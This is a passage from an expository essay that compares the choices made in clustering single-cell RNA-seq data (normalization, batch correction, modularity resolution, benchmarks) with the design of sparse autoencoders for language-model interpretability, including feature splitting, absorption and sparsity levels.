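- They split the genes of ten datasets at random into two halves and checked whether a cell had the same neighbours in both.
- They simulated cells whose true neighbours they knew.
- They took five datasets with more than 50,000 molecules per cell, discarded all but about 5,000, and checked whether cells kept the neighbours on which all the transformations had agreed in the full data.

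The plain logarithm followed by principal component analysis did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods. A scale of 1,000,000 did poorly, as the theory predicts. Selecting variable genes or rescaling every gene to the same variance didn't help, but the number of components mattered a lot. Even good methods often recovered few neighbours. On one dataset, the best method recovered 34 of 50 neighbours using the other half of the genes, compared with 9 for untransformed counts. But in one of the tests with discarded molecules, the best method recovered only 2.9 of 50 and the untransformed counts 1.5, partly because the transformations had agreed on few neighbours to begin with.

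The test that splits the genes could favour a transformation that leaves the influence of each cell's total molecule count in the data. Both halves of a cell's genes share that total, so the test could find the same neighbours twice because their totals are similar. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber also analyzed droplets that all held the same RNA solution, so any structure had to come from the measurement. After the log transformation, the droplets still differed strongly by the number of molecules captured, and Pearson residuals mixed them better. The other two tests point in the same direction as the gene-splitting test, so shared totals probably don't explain the whole result.

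The best transformation can also depend on the algorithm and the tissue. Wang, Gao and Liu (2020), in *Impact of data preprocessing on cell-type clustering based on single-cell RNA-seq data*, ran five clustering methods on eight datasets after taking logarithms, rescaling every gene to the same mean and variance, computing Pearson residuals, or leaving the data untransformed. For SC3, which runs a simple clustering algorithm many times and combines the results, replacing the logarithm with rescaling raised the ARI against the published cell types from 0.22 to 0.59 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.51 to 0.34 on another. The logarithm, SC3's default, was not the best choice on any of the eight datasets, although on one its ARI was only 0.002 below the best.

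Choosing the best transformation this way requires the published cell types, which nobody has for a new tissue. Wang and colleagues propose a score that doesn't need them and should be low when the ARI is high. The correlation between the score and the ARI was −0.99 on one dataset and −0.02 on another.

### One dataset, two packages

Rich and colleagues traced why Seurat and Scanpy, which many analysts treat as two versions of the same workflow, produced default clusters of the same blood cells with an ARI of only 0.53. Both packages normalized the data identically but then selected different variable genes, with a Jaccard index (the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.22. The first principal component pointed in nearly the same direction in both packages, the second components were 30 degrees apart, and later ones were almost perpendicular. In the resulting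 graphs, the median Jaccard index between a cell's neighbours in Seurat and in Scanpy was 0.11.

The graphs differ partly because the packages use different rules to link cells. Seurat links two cells if they have enough neighbours in common. Scanpy links them if either is among the other's nearest neighbours. Even when Rich and colleagues matched the settings and supplied identical components, the overlap between neighbourhoods was only 0.27. The clusters agree better than the neighbourhoods because most of a cell's neighbours can differ between the graphs and still belong to the same cluster.

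To judge the size of these differences, Rich and colleagues also measured how much the results changed when they discarded data. For most steps of the analysis, keeping less than 5% of the sequencing reads, or less than 25% of the cells, changed the results no more than switching packages did. Some of the difference between packages is avoidable. Both produce the same components when they use the same scaling and the same method for selecting variable genes, and their Leiden algorithms return the same clusters when given the same graph. However, analysts can match the settings of an earlier study only if it reported them.

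### Correcting for batches that don't exist

Laboratories often process cells in several batches, and cells from the same batch tend to resemble each other for technical reasons. Batch correction is meant to remove this resemblance by bringing similar cells from different batches closer together, so it changes the definition of similarity again.

*A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Tran et al., 2020) describes how a popular method, Harmony, corrects for batch effects. Starting from the principal components, Harmony sorts the cells of all batches into provisional clusters, where a cell can belong partly to several. For each cluster, it computes one centre for all the cells and another for each batch. It uses the differences between these centres to shift every cell, then repeats the procedure until the result stabilises. Two cells can therefore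 end up closer together because a provisional clustering put them in the same group, and the final clustering uses the resulting distances.

Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, tested eight methods on real datasets whose cells they had randomly split into two fake batches, A and B. They repeated this 25 times. There was nothing to correct, so the clusters should have stayed the same. On one set of blood cells, the ARI between the clusters before and after correction was 0.93 for Combat, 0.92 for Harmony and 0.82 for Seurat's method. The other five scored considerably lower, and some produced new clusters dominated by one of the random labels. On mouse brain cells, even Combat and Harmony reached only 0.78.

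For comparison, Antonsson and Melsted discarded half of the sequencing reads in one batch and applied no batch correction. On the two datasets where they tried this, only Combat and Harmony consistently changed the clusters less than discarding the reads did.

Correction also changed the marker genes. In the uncorrected blood data, at most 179 genes differed significantly between B cells and one kind of T cell. After correction with Seurat's method or MNN, more than 800 did. Most of the extra genes came from methods that rewrite the counts, so Antonsson and Melsted advise correcting only the distances and running statistical tests on the original counts.

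They recommend only Harmony for general use. But the test measures how much damage a method does when there is no batch effect to correct, so a method that did nothing would pass perfectly. ComBat did well here, although earlier studies had found it worse than newer methods at removing real batch effects. A laboratory with a real batch effect also needs to know how well a method removes it.

### The shape of a group

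Even with the same distances, algorithms differ in the kind of group they find. For example, ten cells might lie on a single axis, one at each whole number from 0 to 8 and one at 10. The k-means algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each cell to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cells, and repeats. With two centres, the best split is 0 to 4 and 5 to 10, because it makes the sum of squared distances to the centres smallest. Single linkage instead groups 0 to 8 and leaves the cell at 10 alone, because the widest gap is between 8 and 10.

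K-means works best when groups are compact, roughly round and similar in size. It tends to cut a long band of cells into pieces, and we would expect cells at different stages of maturing to form such a band.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every cell in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, so the result depends on the measure of distance between groups. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest pair of cells, one from each group. It can therefore follow a long chain of cells, and a few stray cells between two separate types can cause it to merge them. Ward's method merges the two groups whose union least increases the spread within groups, so it favours compact groups, much like k-means.

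Density-based methods define clusters as crowded regions separated by emptier ones. The regions can have any shape, but a type whose cells are rare or scattered may not form a region crowded enough to count as a cluster.

Graph-based methods such as Louvain and Leiden can also find irregularly shaped clusters, because they follow links from neighbour to neighbour. They have trouble with small groups because every cell gets *K* nearest neighbours, however far away they are. If a type has fewer than *K* cells, some of each cell's neighbours must belong to other types.

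### Benchmarks of clustering algorithms

*A systematic performance evaluation of clustering methods for single-cell RNA-seq data* (Duò, Robinson and Soneson, 2020; first appeared in 2018) compared 14 methods on nine real and three simulated datasets. All methods received the same cells and genes and the true number of clusters, and their results were scored by ARI against known groups. SC3 and Seurat did best overall, and only these two separated the cell types well in the droplet data. A simpler method, k-means applied after t-SNE, beat many algorithms designed for single cells. It did poorly on two datasets in which some groups lay inside others, as expected from the cluster shapes k-means favours.

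The shape of the groups doesn't explain the ranking, though. SC3 and Seurat ranked highest, but SC3 combines many runs of k-means while Seurat clusters a graph. Methods of the same family also didn't give especially similar clusters. The nine real datasets come from only four experiments, some of which Duò and colleagues used in several versions, so the ranking is based on less varied data than the number of datasets suggests.

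*Benchmark and Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Clustering Methods* (Krzak, Raykov and colleagues, 2019) also varied the settings, testing 143 possible combinations across 13 methods on 17 real datasets and on simulations. No method performed best on every dataset, and the performance of several depended strongly on the settings, so a ranking of algorithms means little without the settings used. Seurat was among the worst methods when the user fixed the number of components, but among the good ones when it used its own procedure. One combination in another package, sincell, returned as many clusters as there were cells.

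Krzak and colleagues also found no significant effect of filtering genes and normalizing counts before clustering, which seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues. But Krzak and colleagues compared performance over all the datasets together. If a transformation helps on some datasets and hurts on others, as rescaling did for SC3, the effects can cancel out in such a test and still be large for anyone working on a single tissue. Krzak and colleagues also varied the preprocessing less than Wang and colleagues, who compared quite different transformations.

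In *On the benchmarking of clustering algorithms and hyperparameter influence*, Szmigiel, Costa Filho and Campello (2025) compared only Leiden and Louvain, but tested 34,911,660 combinations of settings across 22 datasets. They found no significant difference in performance between the two. In this test, the choice of algorithm, which papers usually name, mattered less than the method of building the graph and the quality function (the score that the algorithm optimizes, such as modularity). The best results came from graphs in which the strength of a link depends on the share of neighbours that two cells have in common. Weighting the links with a method borrowed from UMAP sometimes made the results less sensitive to the number of neighbours.

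### Where the "true" labels come from

All of these benchmarks need correct answers, which often come from clustering themselves. A laboratory might cluster its cells with Seurat, name the clusters and publish the names. A benchmark then treats those names as the truth and tests Seurat against other methods. If Seurat had split a continuous band of cells at an arbitrary point, another run may well split it at the same point and score close to 1, while a method that correctly left the band whole would score 0.

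Duò and colleagues point out that most public droplet datasets got their labels this way, which favours methods similar to the one that produced the labels. They therefore used labels that didn't depend on the RNA data, for example from cells that a machine had sorted by their surface proteins before sequencing. *A critical assessment of clustering algorithms to improve cell clustering and identification* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) states where the labels for each of its ten datasets came from. Three sets of labels came from single-cell RNA sequencing itself and seven from the experiment. Because few datasets have labels that a laboratory has verified, Szmigiel and colleagues accept that some labels come from clustering, and they designed their comparison to reduce the resulting bias.

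But independent labels don't always describe cell types. In one of the datasets of Liang and colleagues, the labels record which substance the researchers had added to the cells. No algorithm could recover these labels, probably because the treatments barely changed the cells' overall gene activity. In one of the experiments used by Duò and colleagues, the labels record when the researchers collected developing muscle cells, and every method scored below 0.5. Cells collected at the same time can be at different stages of development, so a low score here doesn't show that the clusters were wrong.

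Liang and colleagues also favour methods that find more, clearly separated clusters within a known type, which they treat as a sign that a method can detect subtypes. Without independent evidence for the subtypes, this can reward over-clustering. *scCluBench* (2025), a newer benchmark, adds standard procedures for finding marker genes and naming clusters, because earlier studies handled these steps inconsistently. This makes results easier to compare, but the procedures can still reproduce errors in the labels they start from.

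### Autoencoders and the geometry of concepts

Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoder variants by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that the choice of variant also determines which features an autoencoder can find, much as a clustering algorithm favours groups of a certain shape. They use "concepts" to mean properties of the data, such as a part of speech or the object in a photograph.

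Their argument is about the region of activation space in which a latent is active. Since a ReLU latent depends on a weighted sum of the activations, the border of its region is flat, and the latent is active everywhere on one side of it. JumpReLU changes the threshold but the border stays flat. Such a latent can respond to only one concept if a flat border separates that concept from all the others, which isn't always possible. If three concepts lie along one direction at −3, 1 and 3, a latent active below 0 isolates the first and a latent active above 2 isolates the third, but no single cut-off isolates the concept at 1.

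In a TopK autoencoder, a latent activates only if it is among the *k* largest, so its region also depends on the other latents. Hindupur and colleagues show that these regions suit concepts that differ in direction. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. In real networks, concepts seem to differ in how many dimensions they need. The paper cites earlier work that found a single direction for whether a statement is true and a two-dimensional circle for the days of the week.

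To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues built another variant, SpaDE, in which each latent has its own point in activation space and responds to inputs near it. The points work rather like the centres in k-means, and the number of active latents can vary. The researchers then made artificial data that break the assumptions of the other variants.

In one experiment, the concepts were clusters of points in two dimensions, some close to the origin and others further out. The score was F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on all examples of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a concept that a straight line could separate, but stayed below about 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. TopK did rather poorly on both, although its best latent captured the separable concept well.

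In another experiment, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK could account for 80% of a concept's variance only when *k* was larger than the number of dimensions the concept occupied. A *k* of 8 was enough for the smallest concept but far too low for the others. The other variants used more latents for the larger concepts.

The pattern was similar in trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial grammar and looked for latents that matched parts of speech. For each part of speech, SpaDE had a latent with a perfect F1 score, while the scores of ReLU and JumpReLU were lower and peaked at different sparsities. They also compared latents from DINOv2, an image model, with ten classes of photographs. SpaDE again had the best single latents, with a perfect score on four classes, including French horns and gas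 pumps.

These experiments are good evidence that the variants aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence about which one to use on a large language model. They use concepts that exclude each other, as cell types do, with each word either a noun or a verb and each photograph showing either a fish or a horn. In ordinary text many features are active at once, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that latents may then occur together in other patterns. The F1 score is also calculated for one latent at a time, so a concept that an autoencoder spreads over several latents can appear to be missing. SpaDE also assumes that concepts are separated by distance. In the two-dimensional experiment it seems to have split one concept into two subgroups, which a biologist would call over-clustering.

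Benchmarking is harder for neural networks than in biology. Hindupur and colleagues could calculate F1 scores because they knew the concepts in advance, just as Duò and colleagues had cells sorted by a machine. GPT-2 has no such list of known concepts. If researchers used the latents of a TopK autoencoder as the list, another TopK autoencoder would have the same advantage that Seurat has on labels made with Seurat.

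The scale factor has a counterpart in autoencoders, the size of the activations. If all activations are multiplied by 10 and the latents' values grow in proportion, the squared error in the basic ReLU autoencoder's loss becomes 100 times as large, but the sparsity penalty only 10 times. This has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight $\lambda$ by 10, so more latents will be active. Two layers whose activations differ in size will therefore give different sparsity at the same $\lambda$. TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, so in principle multiplying all activations by a common factor makes no difference to them.

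Dividing each token's activation vector by its own length is a bigger change, and resembles dividing a cell's counts by their total. Without this step, tokens with long vectors dominate training, because a 10% error on a vector of length 10 adds 100 times as much to the loss as a 10% error on a vector of length 1. Normalizing makes all tokens count equally, but it also makes concepts that differ only in length identical, so the concepts at 1 and 3 in the example above would merge. This loses information if the network uses length to store it, and Hindupur and colleagues cite work suggesting that some networks do.

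The training text matters because the loss is an average over tokens. A latent for something rare in the text hardly lowers that average. If the text contains no Korean, training does not push the autoencoder to learn a latent for it, even if the language model handles Korean well. Cell clustering has the same limitation, since the variable genes and the principal components depend on which cells are in the sample.

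## Resolution: how many categories there are

Two analysts who agree on how similar all the cells are can still disagree about how many groups the cells form. In graph clustering, the number of groups depends mostly on the resolution setting. In a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary size and sparsity settings play a similar role.

### How the resolution setting works

Louvain and Leiden usually search for the division of the graph with the highest modularity. With the resolution setting written as $\gamma$, modularity is:

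$$Q = \sum_{s}\left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $l_s$ is the number of links inside cluster $s$, $L$ is the number of links in the graph, and $d_s$ is the sum of the link counts of the cluster's cells, so a link between two of them counts twice. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the cluster. The squared term is the share expected if the links were random but every cell kept its number of links. This expected share grows with the square of the cluster's size, so a higher $\gamma$ mainly penalizes large clusters.

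Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, worked through a simple case with $\gamma = 1$. Their graph has 30 groups of five cells. Each cell is linked to every other cell in its group, which makes ten links per group, and a single link joins each group to the next, forming a ring. The graph has 330 links in total, and anyone who saw a drawing of it would count 30 groups. The table compares this division with two coarser ones.

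| Division | Share of links inside clusters | Expected share | Q at γ = 0.4 | Q at γ = 1 | Q at γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 single groups | 300/330 | 1/30 | 0.896 | 0.876 | **0.859** |
| 15 pairs | 315/330 | 1/15 | 0.928 | **0.888** | 0.855 |
| 10 triples | 320/330 | 1/10 | **0.930** | 0.870 | 0.820 |

At $\gamma = 1$, the pairs have the highest modularity, so an algorithm that finds the maximum returns 15 clusters of ten cells. Splitting the pairs lowers the share of links within clusters by 15/330, or 1/22, and the expected share by 1/30. The 30 single groups therefore have higher modularity only if $\gamma/30$ is more than 1/22, which requires $\gamma$ to be more than 30/22, or about 1.36. At $\gamma = 1.5$, the algorithm returns the 30 groups.

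The threshold also depends on the size of the whole graph. For a ring of $n$ such groups, it is $n/22$. With 20 groups, $\gamma = 1$ keeps them apart. Adding ten more groups to the far side of the ring makes the original ones merge with their neighbours, although nothing in or near most of them has changed. With 300 groups, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 13.6 to keep them apart. Fortunato and Barthélemy call this the resolution limit. They consider two groups that share a single link and each have one more link to the rest of the graph, and show that merging them raises modularity at $\gamma = 1$ if each has fewer than $\sqrt{L/2}$ links inside. In the ring of 30, each group has ten links inside, which is below the limit of 12.8.

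Real networks have the same problem. Fortunato and Barthélemy divided the network of 306 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and found the highest modularity, 0.40, with four clusters. When they searched inside each cluster separately, they found 15 smaller ones in total, and this division had a modularity of 0.36. Each of the 15 still had more internal links than expected by chance, which is modularity's criterion for a cluster. In a yeast gene regulation network, the same search split 9 clusters into 57. Searching inside a cluster ignores its links to the rest of the network. Fortunato and Barthélemy don't consider the procedure safe, but they recommend inspecting every cluster this way.

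Biologists often do something similar when they recluster the cells within one cluster, such as the T cells, but their second round usually does more than raise the resolution. If they also reselect variable genes and recompute principal components, they change which cells count as similar.

One can also replace modularity with the constant Potts model, which counts the links inside each cluster and subtracts $\gamma$ times the number of cell pairs in it. Merging two neighbouring groups in the ring adds one link and 25 pairs, so it raises the score only if $\gamma$ is below 1/25, however many groups the ring has. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) cites a proof that this model is free of the resolution limit under a common definition, but objects that the definition is too weak. A method that returns every connected part of a graph as one cluster also meets the definition,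 even though it would return the whole ring as a single cluster. Users of the constant Potts model must also still choose $\gamma$.

### Estimating the number of cell types

Many programs set the number of clusters automatically. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested 14 of them, including two of their own, in *Benchmarking clustering algorithms on estimating the number of cell types*. They built test datasets by drawing cells from Tabula Muris, an atlas of 20 mouse organs, which let them set the number of cell types in each dataset. The main test used 160 datasets with 5 to 20 types and 200 cells of each type.

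Monocle3, scLCA and one of Yu and colleagues' own methods had the smallest typical errors. SC3, ACTIONet and Seurat tended to find too many cell types, while SHARP and densityCut found too few. Three other methods gave very unstable estimates. The type of algorithm doesn't explain these differences. Monocle3, ACTIONet and Seurat all cluster cells by finding densely linked parts of a graph, but Monocle3 was among the best and the other two overestimated. The researchers left most settings at their defaults, so Seurat's result largely reflects its default resolution.

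With more cells per type, most methods gave less variable estimates of the number of types, but SC3, ACTIONet and Seurat overestimated even more. For ACTIONet and Seurat, which cluster a graph of cells, this may be because each cell keeps about the same number of neighbours. A type with 1,000 cells then forms a larger and sparser part of the graph than one with 50, and some patches of it are better linked than others by chance. When some types had ten times as many cells as others, the estimates generally fell. This brought Seurat's estimates closer to the true number, because they had been too high, but made those of several better methods too low.

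Yu and colleagues also found that SC3's clusters agreed fairly well with the atlas labels even though it clearly overestimated the number of cell types. This is possible because scores such as the ARI count pairs of cells, and splitting off a few small clusters changes few pairs.

But the "true" number in this benchmark is the number of labels in the atlas, so it has the same weakness as other benchmarks that rely on published labels. The types also came from many organs, so most were probably easier to tell apart than neighbouring types in one tissue. The benchmark is better at showing that programs disagree, and in which direction each one errs, than at showing which program to trust on a new tissue.

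A more biological rule is to raise the resolution until the clusters no longer differ in gene activity. The program *scClustViz* (Innes and Bader, 2019) compares each cluster with its nearest neighbour and requires at least one gene to be significantly more active in the cluster than in the neighbour. Innes and Bader reason that a biologist should be able to find a real type in the tissue by staining for its marker genes. However, the test uses the same data that produced the clusters (double dipping), so it is too lenient, and statisticians have developed stricter stopping rules.

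### Finer clusters and replicability

Analysts often run several clustering algorithms and compare the results. *Improving replicability in single-cell RNA-Seq cell type discovery with Dune* (Roux de Bézieux, Street and colleagues, 2024) presents Dune, a program that uses these comparisons to decide which clusters to merge. Dune measures agreement by normalized mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if each clustering completely determines the other, and 0 if a cell's cluster in one gives no information about its cluster in the other.

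Suppose one clustering of six cells is {A, B}, {C} and {D, E, F}, and another is {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. Their NMI is 0.81. Merging {A, B} with {C} in the first clustering raises it to 1, while merging {C} with {D, E, F} lowers it to 0.48. Dune tries merging each pair of clusters within each clustering, keeps the merge that raises the average NMI most, and repeats until no merge raises the average. On one set of 6,300 mouse brain cells, it raised the average NMI between the results of SC3, Seurat and Monocle from 0.79 to 0.86.

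The idea behind Dune is that algorithms tend to agree on the broad structure of the data and differ in arbitrary choices about finer divisions. If so, merging clusters removes those choices. In a simulated example with nine groups of points, Roux de Bézieux and colleagues asked two algorithms for 20 clusters each, and Dune reduced both results to roughly the nine groups. But because the algorithms all receive the same data, they may cut a continuum at the same place. Merging the two pieces would then lower the agreement, so Dune keeps the cut. Dune also can't split clusters, so the clusterings it starts from must be too fine rather than too coarse.

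Roux de Bézieux and colleagues tested how well clusters replicate across datasets. They separately clustered two sets of mouse brain data, one from whole cells and the other from cell nuclei, and calculated the share of cells that belonged to a cluster with a match in the other dataset. This share fell as the number of clusters rose, whether they used SC3, Seurat or Monocle. They saw a similar decline in two sets of human pancreas cells from different laboratories.

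Because of this decline, a fine cluster from a single dataset is weaker evidence for a cell type than a coarse one, even when both come from the same run of the same program. The decline doesn't prove that the finer clusters are noise. Some real subtypes will fail to replicate because a small cluster has fewer cells to match and two technologies may not detect the same subtle differences. The decline also doesn't identify a best number of clusters. If the share of matching cells were the only criterion, an analyst could stop at two clusters, neurons and all other cells.

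Merging with Dune improved this share more than two other ways of merging clusters in all 18 comparisons. In separate tests, Dune preserved rare types about 75% of the time. But Dune returns an improved version of every clustering it receives, so the analyst still has to pick one. Roux de Bézieux and colleagues tried choosing by a standard score of how compact and separate the clusters are. This worked well on the simulated and mouse brain data, but in the pancreas data the clustering with the best score replicated worst.

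### Types within types

Roux de Bézieux and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for one optimal number of cell types, because cell types form a hierarchy. Brain cells can be split into neurons and other cells, and neurons into those that excite their targets and those that inhibit them. Each of these groups can be split further. So 2, 10 and 49 can all be right, at different levels of the hierarchy. Yu and colleagues likewise note that their benchmark treats types as separate, although many tissues contain types within types.

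This seems right to me for most tissues, and it explains why a single resolution for the whole dataset works badly.

Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a graph with two groups of 20 fully linked nodes and two groups of five. Maximizing modularity at $\gamma = 1$ separates the large groups but merges the small ones. An analyst who raises the resolution until a rare cell type separates from its neighbour may also split a common type.

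Some algorithms therefore return several levels. On a ring of 24 groups, the algorithm in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) merged several groups at its first level but separated all 24 at its second. A biologist with a tree of clusters still needs evidence, but uses it to decide whether each branch divides further rather than how many types there are. The answer can differ between branches.

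Not every difference between cells fits into a tree, either. Many cell types include dividing cells, so type and division cross each other like the rows and columns of a table. A tree has to split the cells by either type or division first, and then split each of those groups by the other.

### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger autoencoder on the same activations, several more specific latents often replace a single latent from the smaller one. They call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. It had separate latents for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lowercase l, rather than one for both. This does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and together they cover all words that start with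 L.

Absorption is more troublesome. Another autoencoder for the same model had a latent that responded to words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A different latent, which responded to "short" in its various spellings, activated instead.

To find out what the model used, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations represents "starts with S". The direction of the "short" latent had a similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". When the researchers switched it off, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the part of its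 direction that matched the probe, so for this word the "short" latent supplied the general "starts with S" feature in place of the main latent.

Sparsity explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Two latents can reconstruct it with a value of 1 each, a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct it just as well with a value of 1.41. This takes one active latent instead of two and gives a smaller L1 penalty, provided the general "starts with S" latent stays off.

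Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial example with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, its latent absorbed the more general feature. They then looked for absorption of first-letter features in hundreds of autoencoders for real language models and found it in every one. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure counts only cases in which one latent clearly takes over and the general latents do not activate at all, so it probably misses some cases.

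### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Splitting alone is compatible with a fixed set of features that larger autoencoders describe in more detail. Leask and colleagues tested the stronger claim that autoencoders can find a canonical set, which would be unique, complete and made up of indivisible features. They trained eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

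"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving single latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a method called stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent is novel, meaning it carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and now adds it twice. In that case, one can swap the latent with its counterparts in the smaller autoencoder. Testing all combinations would take too long, so the paper uses a cosine similarity threshold instead. On GPT-2, latents whose similarity to their closest counterpart was below 0.7 usually improved the reconstruction, so the paper classes all of them as novel.

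By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder were novel compared with the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed this feature rather than describing it more coarsely. The number of novel latents depends on the threshold, which was 0.4 for Gemma instead of 0.7.

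To test whether latents are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It used 2,304 latents to reconstruct 49,152 directions, with about four latents for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test of 1,000 latents, a language model had to pick each latent out of five options using descriptions of its parts. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

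The parts also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2. So a larger dictionary both adds new information and recombines what a smaller one already had, which is a strong argument against expecting the list of features to stabilize as it grows. The evidence that features can be divided is a little weaker, because the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions and, as a sparse autoencoder itself, has the same tendency to split and absorb features. Being able to describe "Einstein" as a German scientist doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

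Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits the task. This resembles the Bioconductor handbook's advice on clustering and has the same drawback.

### Why training favours these results

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both splitting and absorption from the training objective. It analyzes the basic objective, squared error plus an L1 penalty, and works out which sets of features can be a minimum.

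If a "labrador" latent is active only when a "dog" latent is, training can tilt the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog" and reduce the "dog" latent's activity by a matching amount whenever "labrador" is active. The reconstruction stays the same and the total activity falls, so the loss falls. This works whatever the angle between the two directions, unless they are identical. The original pair therefore can't be a minimum of the loss, even if the network represents exactly these two features.

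If "labrador" were sometimes active without "dog", the same change would require a negative value for "dog" in those cases, which the autoencoder doesn't allow. Such exceptions keep two features separate. More generally, Dorrell shows that features are stable if each one still takes its full range of values when any other is off. Mutually exclusive categories are also stable if each is absent at least half the time.

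An autoencoder can therefore reach a minimum by turning a hierarchy into categories that exclude each other. In splitting, it replaces a "dog" latent with latents for "labrador", "poodle" and so on. On this account, absorption is a form of splitting in which the autoencoder also keeps a latent for dogs that none of the breed latents cover.

The same reasoning suggests that splitting has no natural end. If an input activates two perpendicular latents with values 3 and 4, the penalty is proportional to their sum, 7. A new latent pointing in the input's direction could replace both with a single value of 5, which lowers the penalty. With enough latents, the objective favours giving each direction in the data its own latent, much as a high enough $\gamma$ gives each cell its own cluster.

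Dorrell tested the conditions on an autoencoder for GPT-2. The 3,700 sufficiently active latents form about 14 million pairs, and no pair broke the rule on text like that used in training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and most of these were hierarchical. This fits the theory, but the conditions are necessary, not sufficient, and the theory ignores the limits that a particular encoder adds. Dorrell checked only samples of larger sets of latents.

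If a large autoencoder's dictionary has latents for dog breeds but none for dogs in general, this is no evidence that the network lacks a general feature for dogs. The training objective would have removed the general latent whether or not the network had that feature.

### Nested dictionaries

If the objective causes the problem, one can change the objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, naming their variant after Russian nesting dolls. Their main autoencoders have 65,536 latents, but the first 2,048 must also reconstruct the activations on their own, as must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Training minimizes the sum of all five reconstruction errors.

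This penalizes absorption. If a latent for "short" comes after the first 2,048, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the word without it. Its error then rises unless the general latent for "starts with S" is also active on "short".

In a small model that Bussmann and colleagues studied, an ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the one for female words no longer responded to it. This kind of gap is called absorption. A nested autoencoder with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still responded to the name. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, the nested autoencoder's absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary one. It used an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the ordinary one.

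The nested autoencoder explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. We would expect slightly worse reconstruction if ordinary autoencoders gain part of their accuracy from splitting and absorption. The result is encouraging because it shows that a large dictionary doesn't have to produce absorption. But Bussmann and colleagues chose the five sizes themselves, and the order of the latents reflects how much each helps the reconstruction. Unlike a tree of cell types, this order doesn't show which specific latent belongs under which general one.

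### How many latents should be active

Researchers usually treat sparsity as a tradeoff, because fewer active latents are easier to interpret but reconstruct less well. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that there is a correct number of active latents and that using a different number produces wrong features.

One experiment used artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features. These mixtures had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct 50 directions at the same L0. An autoencoder that can use only five latents for 11 features has a lower error if each latent also adds a little of the features that tend to occur with its main feature and subtracts a little of those that tend not to. For example, a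 latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of the feature for Harry Potter.

The same problem arose in the ring of cells, where the correct 30 groups had a lower modularity than 15 merged pairs, just as the correct features here have a higher error than the mixtures. In both cases the method optimizes its score but gets the wrong answer, so comparing methods by that score would favor those that make this mistake.

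Too high an L0 also produced mixtures, but many latents stayed correct. An autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training still found the right features, while one whose L0 started at 2 and rose to 11 did not fully recover.

For real models, where nobody knows the right L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average similarity between latents' directions. Latents that mix several features share some of those features, so their directions are more similar. In the artificial data, similarity was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders with an L0 near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

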